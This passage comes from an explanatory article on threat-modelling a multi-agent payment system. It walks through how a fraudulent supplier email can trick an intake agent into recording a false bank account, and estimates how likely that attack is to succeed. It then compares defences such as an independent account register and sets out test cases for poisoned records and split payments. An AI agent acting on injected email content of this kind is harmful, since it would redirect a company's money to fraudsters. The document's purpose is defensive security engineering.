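The scores are less useful for ranking. OWASP warns users not to average them, because they show which risk is worse but not by how much, and to treat scores within the same severity band as equal. Seven of its ten worked examples are Critical (9.0 or more) and the other three are High, so a company with those ten problems would still have to decide which of the seven Critical ones to fix first.

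The mitigation factor is also too coarse to show how well a defence works. It lowers a score by at most a third, whereas a truly independent policy check would make the false account path 20 times less likely to succeed.

### Ranking without incident data

Critics can fairly object that there isn't enough incident data to support such numbers. OWASP concedes that the framework's designers set its 0.67 floor by agreement and that it has not yet been calibrated against real deployments. Published attack success rates are no substitute for incident data, because they come from tests and often count different things.

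The numbers can still help a company choose between designs. Sharma and colleagues want security measurements partly so that engineers can compare architectures. In the false account path, the first two probabilities are the same whether or not the policy check is independent, so they cancel out of the comparison. If the email fooled the intake agent 3% of the time instead of 30%, both results would be ten times lower, but the result with the independent check would still be 20 times lower than the result without it.

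The comparison does depend on the estimates that differ between the designs. If the independent check missed 20% of false accounts instead of 5%, it would be only five times better. The reply therefore works well for choosing between two designs but poorly for setting a security budget, because the company needs absolute numbers to decide whether a countermeasure is worth its price.

Testing can improve some of the estimates. Tripathi and colleagues suggest starting with a guess and updating it with evidence. Suppose the company gives its 30% guess the same weight as ten tests, three of which succeeded. If 4 of 40 real test emails then fool the intake agent, the new estimate is:

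(3 + 4) ÷ (10 + 40) = 0.14

This would lower the success rate of the whole path from 15% to 7%. Such tests measure how often an attack works, but not how often criminals will try it.

### Choosing countermeasures

Yang and colleagues compare defences by asking which path each one cuts, what it can observe, when it can intervene, what it has to trust, and what the company can recover if it fails. The table applies these questions to three possible countermeasures: a filter for suppliers' emails, a separate register of bank accounts that the policy engine reads and only finance employees can change, and a two-day hold on the first payment to any new account.

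| Question | Email filter | Separate register | Two-day hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which path does it cut? | False accounts that arrive by email | Payments to accounts that aren't in the register | Payments to new accounts, if someone notices the fraud |
| What does it see? | The text of each email | The proposed account and the confirmed one | The payment and any warnings during the hold |
| When can it act? | Before the intake agent reads the email | Before the money leaves | Before the money leaves |
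| What must it trust? | The filter's judgement | The employee who confirms accounts, and the enforcement point | Someone to investigate during the hold |
| What can the company recover? | The filter repairs nothing after a miss | The money stays, but the false record needs repair | The company can cancel the payment, but the false record needs repair |

The register is the best first choice. It would catch a false account even if an intruder had changed the store directly, which the filter would miss. The filter could also miss a polite email with no suspicious instruction. The hold depends on someone noticing the fraud, and the real supplier may not complain for weeks.

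The register creates extra work because an employee has to phone the number already on file whenever a supplier changes banks. If 20 suppliers change banks each month and each call takes 15 minutes, the calls take five hours a month.

If the register and the shared store disagree, the policy engine should refuse the payment and raise an alarm. Without the alarm, the false account would stay in the store and could mislead other agents.

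### Recalculating the path

With the register in place, the policy engine no longer reads the record that the attacker changed. How much this helps depends on how new accounts get into the register.

| Source of the account that the policy engine reads | Chance that the engine allows the false account | Chance that the path succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Shared store, as now | 1 | 0.15 |
| Register that the email can't influence | 0.05 | 0.0075 |
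| Register in which an employee wrongly confirms 10% of false accounts | 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.05) = 0.145 | About 0.022 |
| Register that copies the shared store every night | 1 after the next copy | About 0.15 |

The third row is the most realistic, because a fraudster's email can still prompt an employee to change the register. In that row, the path is about seven times less likely to succeed than it is now, rather than 20 times. The nightly copy in the last row defeats the separation. A software engineer might add it later to save employees from entering accounts twice, which would undo the defence without any change to the policy engine.

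With the third row's result in the attack tree, the chance of a wrong payment falls from 19.6% to about 7.5%. The inflated price, at 4%, is now the most likely of the three routes. A register of bank accounts does not catch inflated prices, so the company should next compare each price with the contract.

### Turning threats into tests and logs

A threat model is easier to keep accurate if the company can test every entry. Tripathi and colleagues assign each threat a type of countermeasure, a minimum security level, a check that runs before the action, and the evidence to log. Their tests then specify who acts, through which agent, at what security level and with what action, along with the expected decision and log entry.

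The purchasing company can do the same with its eight threats, using a test account and made-up suppliers.

| Threat | Test | Expected result | What the log must contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflated price | A stand-in pricing agent approves a price 50% above the contract | The system holds the payment for an employee | Both prices and their sources |
| Duplicate task | The intake agent requests payment of a paid invoice | The policy engine refuses | Invoice number, first payment, and the origin of both requests |
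| Poisoned record | A test email announces a new bank account | The account stays the same and an employee gets a request to confirm the change | The email's ID, the old and new accounts, and the employee's decision |
| Leaked terms | The store contains an invented contract term, and the intake agent asks about a price | The question omits the term | Every field that the agent sent |
| Shared source | The shared store has a false account and the register has the right one | The policy engine refuses and raises an alarm | Both accounts, their sources and their version numbers |
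| Split payments | The payment agent requests four payments of €4,900 to one supplier on the same day | The policy engine allows the first and holds the rest | The supplier's running total |
| Outdated status | An employee suspends the supplier between the check and the payment | The enforcement point refuses | The time and result of both checks |
| Stolen credential | Someone uses a test credential from another computer | The bank connection refuses | The credential's ID and the computer's address |

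The sample log entry from Tripathi and colleagues includes the actor, the agent, the decision and any approval, but not where the facts behind the decision came from. An investigator looking into a false account would see a valid decision and no reason to doubt it. The purchasing company therefore needs to log the account that the policy engine compared, where it came from and who last changed it.

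The company should also record how far each test attack gets. Suppose it sends 100 test emails, and 30 of them change a record but none leads to a payment. The overall success rate is zero, but the store now holds 30 false accounts. Yang and colleagues recommend measuring each stage because a single success rate can't distinguish an attack that failed at once from one that spread before something blocked it.

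One test is usually enough to show whether a fixed rule works for a given set of facts. Tests that involve a language model need repeating, because a few clean runs are weak evidence. If the intake agent made a mistake 5% of the time, it would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 60 independent tests without one.

When a test fails, Tripathi and colleagues strengthen the policy and add the failed case to the tests the company runs after every change. This stops an old weakness from returning unnoticed, though it doesn't reveal new ones.

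The full system intervened in 94.8% of unsafe actions, compared with 67.1% for a system that checked only users' roles and lists of permitted tools. But it also interrupted more safe actions (4.2% compared with 2.1%) and completed fewer tasks (86.9% compared with 90.7%).

An intervention doesn't always stop an unsafe action. Of the 798 interventions, 121 only asked for approval. If people had approved all of those requests, the system would have stopped or redirected 80.4% of unsafe actions. Tripathi and colleagues used their own workload and didn't report repeated runs. Their results therefore show that most of the checks worked as designed, but not how well the system would resist determined attackers.

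### When to reopen the model

The company should review the threat model whenever a change could add a route or invalidate an assumption:

- It connects a new agent, tool, store or outside service.
- An agent gets a new permission or a higher spending limit.
- Someone changes who can write to the shared store or the register, or how data gets into either.
- It changes a policy rule or the facts that a rule uses.
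- It changes an agent's model or instructions.
- An outside service changes its tools, its agent card or the version of the protocol it uses.
- A test fails, an incident occurs or researchers publish a relevant new attack.

A review can repeat only the steps that a change affects. After changing the intake agent's model, the company could rerun the email tests and update the 30% estimate. If it connected a second pricing agent, it would need to add rows to the interaction table and look for new paths to a payment.

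Software can enforce some of these reviews. Tripathi and colleagues describe a system in which a change to an approved service's security level blocks the service until someone reviews it. This worked in 61 of 62 test cases, and they attribute the one failure to outdated information about a service. The purchasing company could stop payments if anyone connects a new data source to the register without approval.
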